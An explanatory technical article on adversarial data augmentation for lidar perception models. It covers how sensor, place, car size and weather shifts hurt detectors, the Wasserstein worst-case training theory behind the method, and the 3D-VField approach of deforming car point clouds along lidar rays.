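# Adversarial data augmentation for domain generalisation in lidar perception

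## What changes for a lidar perception model when the sensor or the place changes?

Adversarial data augmentation trains machine-learning models on deliberately difficult versions of their training data. A lidar is a laser scanner that measures the surroundings of a self-driving car or robot as a set of 3D points, and a perception model uses those points to describe the scene, including where the cars, pedestrians and road are. In lidar perception, an algorithm creates the difficult versions by moving, removing or adding points until a trained model makes mistakes. Researchers then train a model on both the original and altered scans, hoping it will cope better with conditions absent from its training data, such as another make of sensor, a foreign country or snow.

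Such conditions can ruin a model's accuracy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained the same car detector once on German recordings and once on American ones, then tested both on American streets. The American-trained detector scored 67.9 out of 100 and the German-trained one 12.3. (The score is average precision, which credits a predicted box only if it overlaps the real car closely enough.)

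The sensor, place, weather and kinds of object in a set of recordings make up its domain. Researchers train a model on source data and test it on target data, which come from another domain.

### From laser pulse to labelled scene

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the range $r$, the distance to the surface that the pulse hit. The sensor's geometry supplies the direction of the pulse: its azimuth $\theta$, the angle around the vertical axis, and its inclination $\varphi$, the angle above or below the horizontal. Together they fix a point in space:

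$$x = r\cos\varphi\cos\theta, \qquad y = r\cos\varphi\sin\theta, \qquad z = r\sin\varphi$$

A common automotive lidar design spins a stack of a few dozen lasers, or beams, set at fixed inclinations, so that each beam traces a ring of points around the vehicle. One full turn is a scan, and its points form a point cloud. Most datasets also store each point's intensity, which is the strength of the returned pulse and depends partly on how reflective the surface is, as Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) explain in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*.

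A lidar ray normally stops at the first solid surface it hits, so a parked van hides both the pedestrian behind it and its own far side. The lidar therefore records only part of a car's surface, often one side and one end, and it records fewer points on more distant cars because the rays spread out.

Perception models take lidar points as input, with or without their intensities. Many first sort the points into a grid of small cells (voxels) or vertical columns and process the grid much as an image model processes pixels, while others work on the points directly. An object detector outputs a labelled 3D box around each object, described by seven numbers: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. Because the lidar records no points from the far side of a car, the detector has to estimate the missing length or width based on the cars in its training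 data. A semantic segmentation model outputs a class for every point, such as road, car or person.

### How researchers score the output

The basic measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of prediction and truth divided by their combined extent. A car 4 m long, 2 m wide and 1.5 m high fills 12 m³. If the predicted box is the right size but sits 1 m too far forward, the two boxes share 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9 m³ and together cover 12 + 12 − 9 = 15 m³, so the IoU is 0.6. This box passes if the threshold for a correct detection is 0.5. It fails at 0.7, the usual threshold for cars, and then counts as both a missed car and a false alarm.

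Size errors compound in three dimensions. A perfectly centred box that is 12% too small in each dimension has an IoU of 0.88³, or about 0.68, which falls below the 0.7 threshold too.

Average precision (AP) sums up a detector's performance at one chosen threshold. Each predicted box carries a confidence score. Lowering the cut-off for that score raises recall, the share of real objects found, but usually costs precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Writing $p(R)$ for the precision at recall $R$, Sun and colleagues define

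$$\mathrm{AP} = 100\int_0^1 \max_{R' \ge R}\, p(R')\, dR$$

Suppose a scan contains two cars like the one above. The detector places the first box exactly and the second 1 m off, with higher confidence in the first. At a threshold of 0.5, both boxes count as correct and the AP is 100. At 0.7, only the first does, so precision is perfect up to a recall of one half, recall goes no higher, and the AP is 50. Because the threshold alone can halve the AP, figures from different papers should be compared with care. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2023), for instance, uses a threshold of 0.7 on German data and 0.5 on American data.

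Segmentation uses the same ratio on points. For the class "car", the IoU is the number of points labelled car in both the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the number labelled car in either. The mIoU is the mean over classes, so a rare class such as bicycle counts as much as road.

### The datasets

Nearly all the evidence comes from a few public datasets. KITTI is a German detection benchmark, and SemanticKITTI adds a class label to each point of scans from the same project. Waymo and nuScenes are large collections with both detection and point labels. Waymo was recorded in the United States, and nuScenes in Boston and Singapore. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced SemanticSTF, a set of 2,076 bad-weather scans from northern Europe, in *3D Semantic Segmentation in the Wild*. The average point counts below come from Sun and colleagues, and the vertical fields of view from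 Eskandar's *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (2024).

| Dataset | Place | Beams | Vertical field of view | Points per scan | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, SemanticKITTI | Germany | 64 | −23.6° to 3.2° | 120,000 | clear |
| Waymo | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 64 on the roof, plus four short-range lidars | −17.6° to 2.4° (roof) | 177,000 | mixed |
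| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 32 | −30° to 10° | 34,000 | mixed |
| SemanticSTF | Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Finland | 64 | – | – | fog, rain, snow |

### What differs in the point clouds

A lidar with more beams samples an object more finely from top to bottom. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 0.43° apart on KITTI and about 1.3° apart on nuScenes, which leaves gaps of 22 cm and 68 cm at a distance of 30 m. A car 1.5 m high at that distance gets six or seven rows of points on KITTI and two on nuScenes. Wang and colleagues counted roughly ten times as many points per car on Waymo as on nuScenes.

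Detectors cope worse with a sensor that returns fewer points than with one that returns more. Eskandar tested nine detectors in both directions by thinning KITTI scans from 64 beams to 16, which isolates the effect of the sensor because nothing else in the scene changes. Detectors trained on 64 beams did badly on 16, while those trained on 16 scored higher on 64-beam scans than on 16-beam ones. Wang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2020, when their nuScenes-trained detector reached an AP of 30.8 on Waymo and only 21.2 on nuScenes. The size of the drop also depends on the type of object. When PV-RCNN, a widely used detector, was trained on 64 beams and tested on 32 and then 16, its score fell from 77.6 to 54.1 for cars and from 54.0 to 27.1 for pedestrians.

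A lidar's vertical field of view affects its scans independently of the number of beams. On a sensor 2 m above the road, the lowest nuScenes beam meets the ground 3.5 m away. Waymo's lowest roof beam meets it at 6.3 m, so the four extra lidars have to cover the ground nearer the vehicle. The field of view also changes the spacing between beams. Waymo's roof lidar spreads 64 beams over 20° while KITTI's spreads 64 over nearly 27°, so the same object at the same distance shows a different pattern of rows.

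Eskandar found a difference in field of view harder to correct for than a lower beam count. PV-RCNN trained on KITTI scans with randomly dropped beams did slightly better on cars in 32-beam KITTI than a model trained directly on 32-beam KITTI (82.7 against 81.5). Between Waymo and nuScenes, where the field of view also differs, the same method scored 24.0, against 37.9 for a model trained directly on the target dataset. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two datasets, and the KITTI test overstates how well the method works because dropping beams there reproduces the target almost exactly.

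Intensity has no common scale. SemanticKITTI stores it between 0 and 1, nuScenes between 0 and 255, and Waymo as raw values without an upper limit. Lehner and colleagues squeezed all of them into the range from 0 to 1 before testing, but the distributions still did not match: with growing distance, intensity mostly falls in SemanticKITTI and rises in the other two. A segmentation model can lean heavily on this signal. They trained a model called Cylinder3D on SemanticKITTI, with and without intensity, and got these mIoU scores:

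| Cylinder3D, trained on SemanticKITTI | Tested on SemanticKITTI | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With intensity | 64.4 | 29.4 |
| Without intensity | 59.2 | 37.4 |

The columns cover different sets of classes, so scores can only be compared within a column. Intensity improves results on the dataset the model was trained on but, on average, worsens them on other datasets. Cars on Waymo are an exception, with an IoU of 72.1 with intensity and 63.7 without, whereas the IoU for people drops from 38.0 without it to 6.7 with it. Setting every intensity to zero while keeping all the points cut the first model's score on SemanticKITTI itself from 64.4 to 12.3.

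Objects also differ from country to country. Wang and colleagues note that the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck more than 5 m long, while in Germany it was a compact car of about 4 m. Of the five datasets they compared, KITTI seems to have the smallest cars and Waymo the largest. A detector tends to predict the sizes it learned in training, and one trained on Waymo and tested in Germany drew boxes the size of American cars around German cars.

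The difference in car size explains most of the drop to the 12.3 quoted at the outset. Wang and colleagues took each predicted box that roughly overlapped a car and gave it the car's true dimensions, leaving its centre and heading alone. This raised the German-trained detector's score on Waymo from 12.3 to 63.0, not far below the 67.9 of the detector trained there. With Germany as the target, detectors from all five datasets performed about equally well once the IoU threshold fell below 0.4. So the detectors had mostly found the cars but drawn the boxes badly, which is less alarming than missing the cars. AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7 does not distinguish between these two faults.

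Those experiments used one detector, but Eskandar's experiments with nine broadly agree with them. When trained on a fifth of Waymo, the nine detectors scored between 5 and 21 AP for cars on KITTI. Many detectors start from anchors, which are template boxes of a preset size, and then adjust them. Shrinking the anchors at test time, without retraining, raised the AP of a detector called SECOND from 16.4 to 66.8 on KITTI. On nuScenes, where cars are about as big as Waymo's but the sensor produces much sparser point clouds, the same change raised it only from 18.7 to 21.3. Car size seems to be the main obstacle on KITTI, and the sensor on nuScenes.

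Average size also doesn't capture every difference in shape. Crashed or vintage cars, for example, can look unlike anything in the training data. Shifts can happen within one country as well. Sun and colleagues compared San Francisco with the suburban areas in the Waymo data, which were recorded with the same sensors. They used a version of AP that also rewards a correct heading. On the suburbs, vehicle detectors scored 44.0 when trained there and 36.7 when trained in San Francisco. On San Francisco pedestrians, detectors scored 47.6 with local training and 29.7 with suburban training, although the suburban data had only about a tenth as many pedestrians to learn from.

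In bad weather, droplets and snowflakes scatter the lidar pulse, which shifts measured distances, changes intensities and loses some points. Xiao and colleagues describe how these effects vary with conditions. Snow produces stray points in the air, and a thick cover of it alters the outline of objects. Rain leaves water on the road that reflects pulses like a mirror and creates false points. Dense fog shortens the sensor's range, but a scan in light fog looks much like one from a clear day.

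*Towards Explicit Geometry-Reflectance Collaboration for Generalized LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather* (2025) reports an mIoU of 24.4 on SemanticSTF for a standard model, MinkNet, trained on clear-weather SemanticKITTI. The "oracle", by convention a model trained on the target data, scores 54.7. MinkNet's IoU is 55.9 for cars, 10.3 for people and zero for bicycles. Weather is probably not the only cause of the drop. MinkNet scored lower in light fog (26.0) than in dense fog (29.5), which is odd if light fog barely changes the scan. Differences in place, sensor unit or scenery presumably account for part of the gap.

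Eskandar's results also cast doubt on treating bad weather purely as a transfer problem. On rainy scans from Kirkland, Washington, detectors trained on clear-weather Waymo data did as well as, and sometimes better than, detectors trained on the Kirkland data. Eskandar concludes that rainy scans are hard to learn from. The amount of training data may also have contributed, since even a fifth of Waymo has about three times as many labelled cars as Kirkland.

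### What counts as generalisation, and what as ordinary augmentation

Domain adaptation uses data or statistics from a target domain to improve a model's results there, whereas domain generalisation uses neither. *Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* (Kong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) states this rule strictly, excluding both target samples and target statistics.

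A method that uses even a little information about the target domain counts as adaptation rather than generalisation. Wang and colleagues' statistical normalisation uses only the differences in average car length, width and height between the two places. They add these differences to every labelled box in the source data, scale the points inside to fit, and train the detector a little further on the result. On Waymo, this raised the German-trained detector's score from 12.3 to 49.4 without using any American scans. It is still adaptation because it uses the average size of American cars. Eskandar's anchor adjustment is also adaptation, because it used labelled target data to find the best anchor size. A manufacturer that knows where its vehicles will drive has good reason to use such information, but generalisation matters for conditions that nobody has identified in advance.

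The usual first step towards domain generalisation is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data as well as the originals. Ordinary augmentation makes random changes, such as flipping, rotating or scaling the whole scan, jittering or dropping points, or pasting in labelled objects cut from other scans. Lehner and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 with PointPillars, a fast detector, trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Without augmentation, it reached an AP of 30.7. The standard augmentations without pasted objects raised this to 37.9, and the full set raised it to 40.9.

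Random alterations can also reduce accuracy. In Eskandar's tests, pasting in objects lowered PV-RCNN's AP for cars from 20.4 to 15.9 when the detector was trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, perhaps because it overfitted to the shapes in the source data. Resizing objects at random, without using any information about the German cars in KITTI, raised SECOND's AP on that dataset from 16.4 to 41.9, but lowered it by 8 points on Waymo itself and by nearly 5 on nuScenes.

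Adversarial augmentation searches for alterations to a training scan that raise the model's error, instead of drawing them at random. Lehner and colleagues use a vector field, a grid of small 3D shifts around an object, and adjust it until a trained detector loses confidence that the object is there. The search uses only source data, so it qualifies as domain generalisation. Any benefit should be measured against a model trained with the standard recipe, which for PointPillars on Waymo means a score of 40.9 rather than 30.7.

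## Why might training on worst-case examples help with data not yet seen?

Searching for alterations that fool a detector on German scans uses no information about American cars, but training on them may still help the detector in America. The main argument for this comes from image recognition. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) starts from ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the source data, where loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. It proposes instead to minimise the average loss on the worst data within some distance of the source. If a target domain also lies within that distance, the loss there cannot exceed the worst case, which training has already reduced.

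### The worst case within a fixed distance

Write $P_0$ for the distribution of the source data, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\ell$ for the loss on an input $X$ with label $Y$. The problem is then

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big]$$

The inner part finds the distribution with the highest expected loss among those in a ball of radius $\rho$ around the source. The outer part adjusts the model to lower that loss.

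The distance $D$ is a Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is pictured as a heap of sand, $D$ is the least total work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where $c$ is the work of moving a grain from one spot to another. A new domain consists of examples that the source lacks, and some other measures of difference only make sense when both distributions contain the same possible examples. A Wasserstein ball also includes distributions with examples outside the source, as Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) point out in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, on which this method builds.

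Volpi and colleagues set the penalty for changing an input to half the squared distance between the features of the original and changed inputs, where features are the values in the network's last hidden layer. The penalty for changing the label is infinite. They chose features over pixels because painting a grey digit red changes most of its pixels but not which digit it is, and in their tests the feature distance gave better accuracy on unseen domains.

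### From a limit to a penalty

Nobody can search through every distribution in the ball, so the method drops the limit $\rho$ and charges a penalty $\gamma$ per unit of distance instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_P \big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] - \gamma D(P,P_0)\big\}$$

Here $Z$ stands for an input with its label. This version splits into a separate problem for each training example. Any way of moving the source data pairs each original example $z_0$ with a moved one $z$, and contributes $\ell(\theta;z) - \gamma c(z,z_0)$ for that pair. No plan can beat the one that maximises this difference for every example on its own, so the inner part equals the source average of

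$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0) = \sup_z \big\{\ell(\theta;z) - \gamma c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

Take a single number $x$ with loss $ax$ and penalty $\gamma(x-x_0)^2$. The slope of $ax - \gamma(x-x_0)^2$ is $a - 2\gamma(x-x_0)$, which reaches zero at $x = x_0 + a/(2\gamma)$. With $a=2$ and $\gamma=5$, the worst point lies 0.2 away from the original. The loss rises by 0.4 and the penalty takes back 0.2. Halving $\gamma$ to 2.5 doubles the shift to 0.4. (With the price of half the squared distance that Volpi and colleagues use, the shift would be $a/\gamma$, twice as far in each case.)

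The same example links $\gamma$ back to $\rho$. Every point moves by 0.2 at a price of $0.2^2$, so the shifted data lie 0.04 from the source, and no data within 0.04 have a higher expected loss. In general, for any $\gamma \ge 0$, every distribution in the ball satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] \le \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]$$

and the best choice of $\gamma$ makes the bound exact. In the example, the right-hand side exceeds the average source loss by 5 × 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is the true worst case.

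In the example, $\phi_\gamma$ exceeds the ordinary loss by $a^2/(4\gamma)$, which grows with the square of the slope. Volpi and colleagues derive a similar result for neural networks. When $\gamma$ is large, training on worst-case points is roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on steep losses. This penalty is arguably a better reason than the ball to expect improvement on unseen data, since a flatter loss should increase less under any small shift in the features.

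### The training loop

The algorithm alternates between training the model and attacking it:

1. Train the model for a while on the current dataset (100 steps in the digit experiments).
2. Copy examples from the dataset and change each copy by gradient ascent. This means working out which small change to every pixel would most increase the loss minus the penalty, making that change, and repeating (15 times for digits).
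3. Add the altered copies to the dataset under their original labels.
4. Go back to step 1, for $K$ rounds in all, then train on everything collected.

Each round creates new examples that target the model as trained so far. Later rounds can also start from copies altered in earlier rounds, so the data may differ more from the source than one round would allow.

Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Accuracy rose on three other digit datasets that look quite different, including photographs of house numbers, but fell on USPS, another handwritten set. They attribute the drop to USPS being so similar to MNIST that a search for the worst case never explores it. The method also mostly helped on simulated street images, most reliably when all the training images showed night scenes.

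Nobody knows the right $\gamma$ for an unknown target, so they also trained seven models to recognise digits, with $\gamma$ values from 1 down to one millionth, and used the most confident model for each image. They call this a heuristic, and it did not carry over easily to segmentation.

### Pushing the examples further out

The penalty keeps altered examples close to the source, which is a drawback if the aim is to imitate a different domain. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, therefore added a term that pushes the other way. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, on the source images. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so its error indicates how far an image is from the source. The search now maximises

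$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{const}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{relax}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the model's loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{const}}$ is the price of moving the features and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{relax}}$ is the reconstruction error. The resulting images look unlike the source but still have similar features. In terms of the theory, the ball gains a hole in the middle, because the new data must lie at least some distance away in the input space.

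They also replaced the collection of models with a single one trained by meta-learning, which here means training a model so that what it learns from one dataset also works on others. At each update, they took a trial step on the source data, measured the resulting model's loss on every altered dataset, and then updated the original parameters to reduce the source loss and those losses together.

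| Trained on MNIST | Mean accuracy on four unseen digit datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.29 |
| Volpi and colleagues | 54.62 |
| Qiao and colleagues, full method | 59.49 |
| – without the reconstruction term | 55.43 |
| – without the feature penalty | 58.70 |
| – without meta-learning | 58.55 |

Removing the term that pushes examples away from the source lowers performance by 4 points, while removing the feature penalty, the only term that keeps them inside the ball, lowers it by less than 1. At least on digits, the gain seems to come more from varied examples than from the constraint that justifies the guarantee.

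Variety helped only up to a point, with accuracy peaking at three altered datasets and falling as more were added. Too large a $\beta$ also reduced accuracy slightly. Qiao and colleagues chose both settings by the best accuracy. If they measured it on the unseen digit datasets, as seems likely, their choice used information from the target data. Gains were smaller on the simulated street images, where the 2018 method improved mIoU by about 1 to 2 points over ordinary training and Qiao and colleagues' method by about 2 to 4.

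### From images to point clouds

Moving each lidar point freely, as one would adjust a pixel's brightness, tends to produce shapes that no scanner would record. To improve generalisation for 3D shapes, *MetaSets* (2022) applied meta-learning to point clouds altered by geometric transformations, without adversarial search. *Manifold Adversarial Learning for Cross-Domain 3D Shape Representation* (Huang, Chen and Fang, 2022) then added an adversarial search, using three transformations from *MetaSets*. The first thins out points at a rate that depends on their distance from a chosen spot, the second deletes a patch, and the third keeps only the points nearest to an imagined viewing plane, as if the object hid its own far side.

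Each transformation has four adjustable numbers, three for the rotation of the object and one for the strength of the effect. The algorithm calculates how each point would have to move to raise the loss, finds the change in the four numbers that comes closest to producing that movement, and applies the transformation again with the new values. The "manifold" of the title is the set of all point clouds that these four numbers can produce from one object. A memory stores the results for later training and is more likely to keep those that lie far from the original object.

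Huang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods when training on clean computer-made shapes and testing on real scans. They acknowledge that, without target data, they cannot tell whether an altered shape has moved towards the target, so they assume that moving away from the source makes overlap with the target more likely.

Their task was to classify single objects, which is very different from detecting cars in a street. Thinning and self-occlusion resemble the effects of using a lidar with fewer beams or seeing only one side of a car. But the method first scales every object to fit a sphere of the same size, and none of the three transformations can turn a compact car into a pickup truck. Differences in car size were the main obstacle to transfer between data from Germany and the United States. The vector fields of Lehner and colleagues, which bend an object's surface,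 come closer to addressing that problem.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only distributions inside the ball around the training distribution, and data from a new sensor may fall outside it. The distance that defines the ball depends on the model's own features, so a change that seems minor to an engineer can be large by this measure. For instance, setting all intensities to zero moves no points, but it ruined Cylinder3D's segmentation.

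Assigning an infinite distance to any label change causes a further problem. If pedestrians make up a larger share of the target data than of the source data, reshaping the source into the target means turning some other class into pedestrians, so the distance between them is infinite. In object detection, box size is part of the label, so on a literal reading Waymo, with its longer cars, lies outside every ball around KITTI, however large. The training loop, however, copies labels without checking them, and *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (Peng, Qiao and Zhao, 2021), an extension of the 2020 method, assumes that they remain correct if the steps are small.

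Even inside the ball, the theory's guarantees are strongest for small shifts, whereas domain generalisation often involves large ones. The theory requires a smooth loss and a $\gamma$ larger than the loss's maximum curvature. If the loss in the one-dimensional example had included a term such as $6x^2$, it would have outgrown a penalty of $5(x-x_0)^2$, and there would have been no worst point. A large $\gamma$ means a small $\rho$, and Sinha and colleagues promise only small to moderate robustness, focusing on imperceptible changes. They also prove that finding the worst case is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a very common non-smooth component, which means that no efficient general method is known. In such a network, gradient ascent may stop short of the worst point and so underestimate the worst-case loss.

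With several source domains, one can at least estimate a radius. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge*, compute an average distribution for each class and set the radius to the distance between that average and the furthest source domain. This assumes that an unseen domain will be no further from the average than the known ones are. On an image benchmark with five classes, the radii were so large that the balls of every pair of classes overlapped, so the same distribution could represent either class. They had to add a minimum separation, which they suggest tuning on a further domain. A ball large enough to cover real differences between domains may therefore be too large for training a useful classifier.

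*On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2022) turns the same theory into a test for trained models. It computes the worst loss within a given distance in feature space. Only the network's last, linear layer acts on the features, so the smoothness requirement doesn't apply to the earlier layers. One unit of distance is how far the source examples must move for the model to misclassify all of them. One model's accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% on unseen image domains at a distance of about 1.2. The same model has zero accuracy on another distribution within that distance, so the worst case is almost no help in predicting accuracy on an actual domain.

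They then trained models to reduce this certified loss. The table shows results for one base method with the largest of three training radii. The test data were rotated digits and, for models trained on cartoons and sketches, art and photographs.

| Unseen domain | Certified loss, before → after | Accuracy (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 30° | 1.87 → 0.87 | 92.1 → 86.9 |
| Digits rotated by 45° | 3.76 → 1.77 | 65.6 → 54.5 |
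| Art | 2.63 → 1.53 | 73.2 → 74.2 |
| Photographs | 2.14 → 1.27 | 91.6 → 89.4 |

In the full results, the certified loss fell in all 24 combinations of two base methods, three radii and four domains, and accuracy fell in 23. Mehra and colleagues regard this as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Their models started from methods already designed for domain generalisation, which may have left less to gain than the ordinary training that Volpi and colleagues improved on. Still, a better worst case clearly does not imply better results on the domains where a model is used, so adversarial augmentation in lidar has to be justified by tests on real target data.

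## How are adversarial examples made that a real lidar could have recorded?

Researchers designed most early attacks on point clouds without considering the sensor, using ModelNet, a collection of synthetic objects. *3D-VField* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2022) aims to make adversarial training examples that a real lidar could have recorded. It bends the visible surface of a car by sliding its points towards or away from the lidar, without adding or removing any.

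They compared it with four older attacks that each compute a separate alteration for every object. The iterative gradient L2 attack shifts each point independently, in any direction, by up to 30 cm in these tests. The Chamfer attack limits the average distance between the original and altered point clouds, so if 10 points out of 1,000 move by 3 m, the average is still no more than 3 cm. In practice it moved a few points a long way. Adversarial removal deletes the 10% of an object's points that most influence the detector, and adversarial generation adds 10% more and moves them to where they most harm detection. All of these attacks except removal can leave a point between two laser beams, or behind a surface that would have blocked the pulse.

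### A grid of shifts that fits every car

3D-VField starts from an empty box the size of a typical car, 4.6 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.6 m high. It fills the box with a grid of 23 × 9 × 8 = 1,656 vectors spaced 20 cm apart. To deform a particular car, it rotates and stretches the grid to fit the car's labelled box, so that the vectors near the front bumper always act on a front bumper. One vector field can therefore deform any car, including cars not used in the search.

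The vectors start with random values between −1 and 1 cm. The algorithm applies them to all the cars in the KITTI training scans, passes the deformed scans to a trained PointPillars detector, and changes the vectors step by step so that the detector does worse. The detector's parameters stay the same throughout.

"Worse" needs a precise definition. Before a detector settles on its output it proposes many boxes $q$, each with a confidence $s$ between 0 and 1. Lehner and colleagues keep the proposals $\mathcal{Q}$ with a confidence above 0.1 and compare each with the true box $q^*$:

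$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{(q,s)\in\mathcal{Q}} -\,\mathrm{IoU}(q^*,q)\,\log(1-s)$$

The search lowers this sum. A proposal with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 contributes −0.8 × ln 0.1 = 1.84, and cutting its confidence to 0.5 reduces that to 0.55. An equally confident proposal with an IoU of 0.2 contributes only 0.46, so suppressing it lowers the sum less, and the search therefore concentrates on boxes that the detector gets nearly right. The sum also falls when a box slides off the car, so the detector may either miss the car or put the box in the wrong place.

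### Keeping each point on its ray

A lidar fires each pulse in a known direction and measures only the range, so a surface a little further back would have given a point with the same azimuth and inclination. Moving a point along its ray therefore gives a point that the same pulse could have produced, but moving it sideways usually doesn't.

The method enforces this by projection. For a sensor at the origin and a point $\mathbf{p}$, the ray has the direction $\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{p}/\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert$. A vector $\mathbf{v}$ from the grid contributes only its component along that direction:

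$$\mathbf{r} = (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

Suppose a point on a car lies at (12, 5, 0) m, which is 13 m from the sensor, so $\mathbf{u}$ = (12/13, 5/13, 0). The nearest vector is (0.20, −0.10, 0.05) m. Its component along the ray is (0.20 × 12 − 0.10 × 5)/13 = 0.146 m, so the point would move 14.6 cm away from the sensor.

Without the projection, the point would move to (12.20, 4.90, 0.05) m, changing its azimuth by 0.7° and its inclination by 0.2°. With beams about 0.43° apart, as in KITTI, the new point would sit roughly halfway between two beams, where no laser fires.

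Projection also keeps occlusion realistic. Each ray carries one point before and after the change, so no point can end up hidden behind another on the same ray, and the unseen far side of the car stays unseen. The rule needs only the sensor's position. Lehner and colleagues also applied it to indoor depth-camera scans of beds, sofas and chairs, with a tighter limit of 10 cm.

### Smoothing the surface

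If every point followed only its nearest vector, the surface would break into steps wherever one vector's territory ended and the next began. The method therefore averages over the $k = 2$ nearest vectors, and the closer one counts for more. In the 2023 journal version of the method, Lehner and colleagues make the final shift of point $i$ a weighted average:

$$\mathbf{m}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{ij}\,\mathbf{r}_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1/d_{ij}}{1/d_{i1} + \dots + 1/d_{ik}}$$

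where $d_{ij}$ is the distance from the point to the grid position of vector $j$, and $\mathbf{r}_{ij}$ is that vector after projection onto the ray.

Suppose the second-nearest vector in the example is (−0.10, 0.10, 0) m, which gives a shift of −5.4 cm along the ray, towards the sensor. If it is twice as far from the point as the first vector, say 20 cm against 10 cm, it gets half the weight. The combined shift is (2 × 14.6 − 5.4)/3, or about 8 cm outwards, which moves the point from (12, 5, 0) to roughly (12.07, 5.03, 0) m. A real echo from there would arrive about half a nanosecond later. For a neighbouring point with the two distances reversed, the shift is only about 1.3 cm, so the surface bends gradually between the two vectors. Because only two vectors are used, the shift can still jump slightly where one of the nearest vectors is replaced by another.

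The 2022 paper by Lehner and colleagues gives a different formula, which multiplies each projected vector by its distance, adds the results and divides by $k$. Taken literally, this gives more distant vectors more influence and makes the answer depend on the unit of length. The same example comes to about 2 mm if all distances are in metres and 19 cm if they are in centimetres. Both papers report the same detection scores for the method, so the earlier formula is probably a misprint.

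To keep the deformations small, the algorithm also cuts the vectors back to a limit of 30 cm after each step of the search. This procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), is standard in adversarial attacks. As published in 2022, the limit applies to each of a vector's three coordinates, which would allow a vector up to 52 cm long and, in the example, a shift of up to 39 cm along the ray. But Lehner and colleagues call 30 cm the maximum deformation, so their code may also limit the vector's length.

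### Why one field is not enough

When Lehner and colleagues used a single field for the whole dataset, the cars hardly changed shape. The reason lies in the projection. Write $\mathbf{g}$ for the direction and rate at which a point's movement raises the loss, and $w$ for a vector's weight in the average above. The point then contributes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \mathbf{v}} = w\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

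to the gradient for that vector, so every car pulls the vector along its own line of sight. These pulls conflict. A forward-pointing vector on the left side of a car draws points towards a lidar ahead of the car, but pushes them away from a lidar behind it. A field that has to serve all viewing angles settles on a compromise, and little of that compromise survives projection onto any particular ray.

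The solution was to sort the cars into 12 groups of 30° each, by the angle between the car's heading and the ray from the sensor. A car straight ahead driving away and a car on the right driving off to the right both have their rear facing the lidar, so they belong to the same group. To add variety, the algorithm learns six fields for each group, each from a different random start. The 72 fields contain about 120,000 vectors in all, whereas attacks that shift every point separately needed between 10 and 13 million.

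Once the fields are complete, the second stage trains a new detector on the KITTI scans with all the usual augmentations and one addition. In each scan, the algorithm picks one car at random and deforms it with one of the six fields for its viewing angle. It leaves the other cars unchanged so that the detector also learns what normal cars look like. The next time it uses the same scan, it may apply a different field to the same car. The same field also affects two cars differently, because it stretches to fit each car's size and each car's points fall in different places between the vectors.

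### One attack instead of a repeated one

In symbols, with $\theta_0$ for the frozen detector and $T_V(x)$ for a scan $x$ deformed by the fields $V$, the two stages are

$$V^* = \arg\min_{V}\;\sum_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta_0;\,T_V(x)\big) \qquad\text{and then}\qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\theta;\,T_{V^*}(x)\big)\big]$$

The search for $V^*$ stays within the 30 cm limit and deforms all the cars in a scan, while the training stage deforms only one.

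The algorithm of Volpi and colleagues attacks the model again after every round of training. Here the attack happens only once, against a detector that will be discarded. The new detector never faces deformations designed to exploit the weaknesses it develops during training. The worst-case guarantee doesn't carry over, partly for this reason and partly because the method limits how far surfaces move in space, not how far the distribution moves in the model's features.

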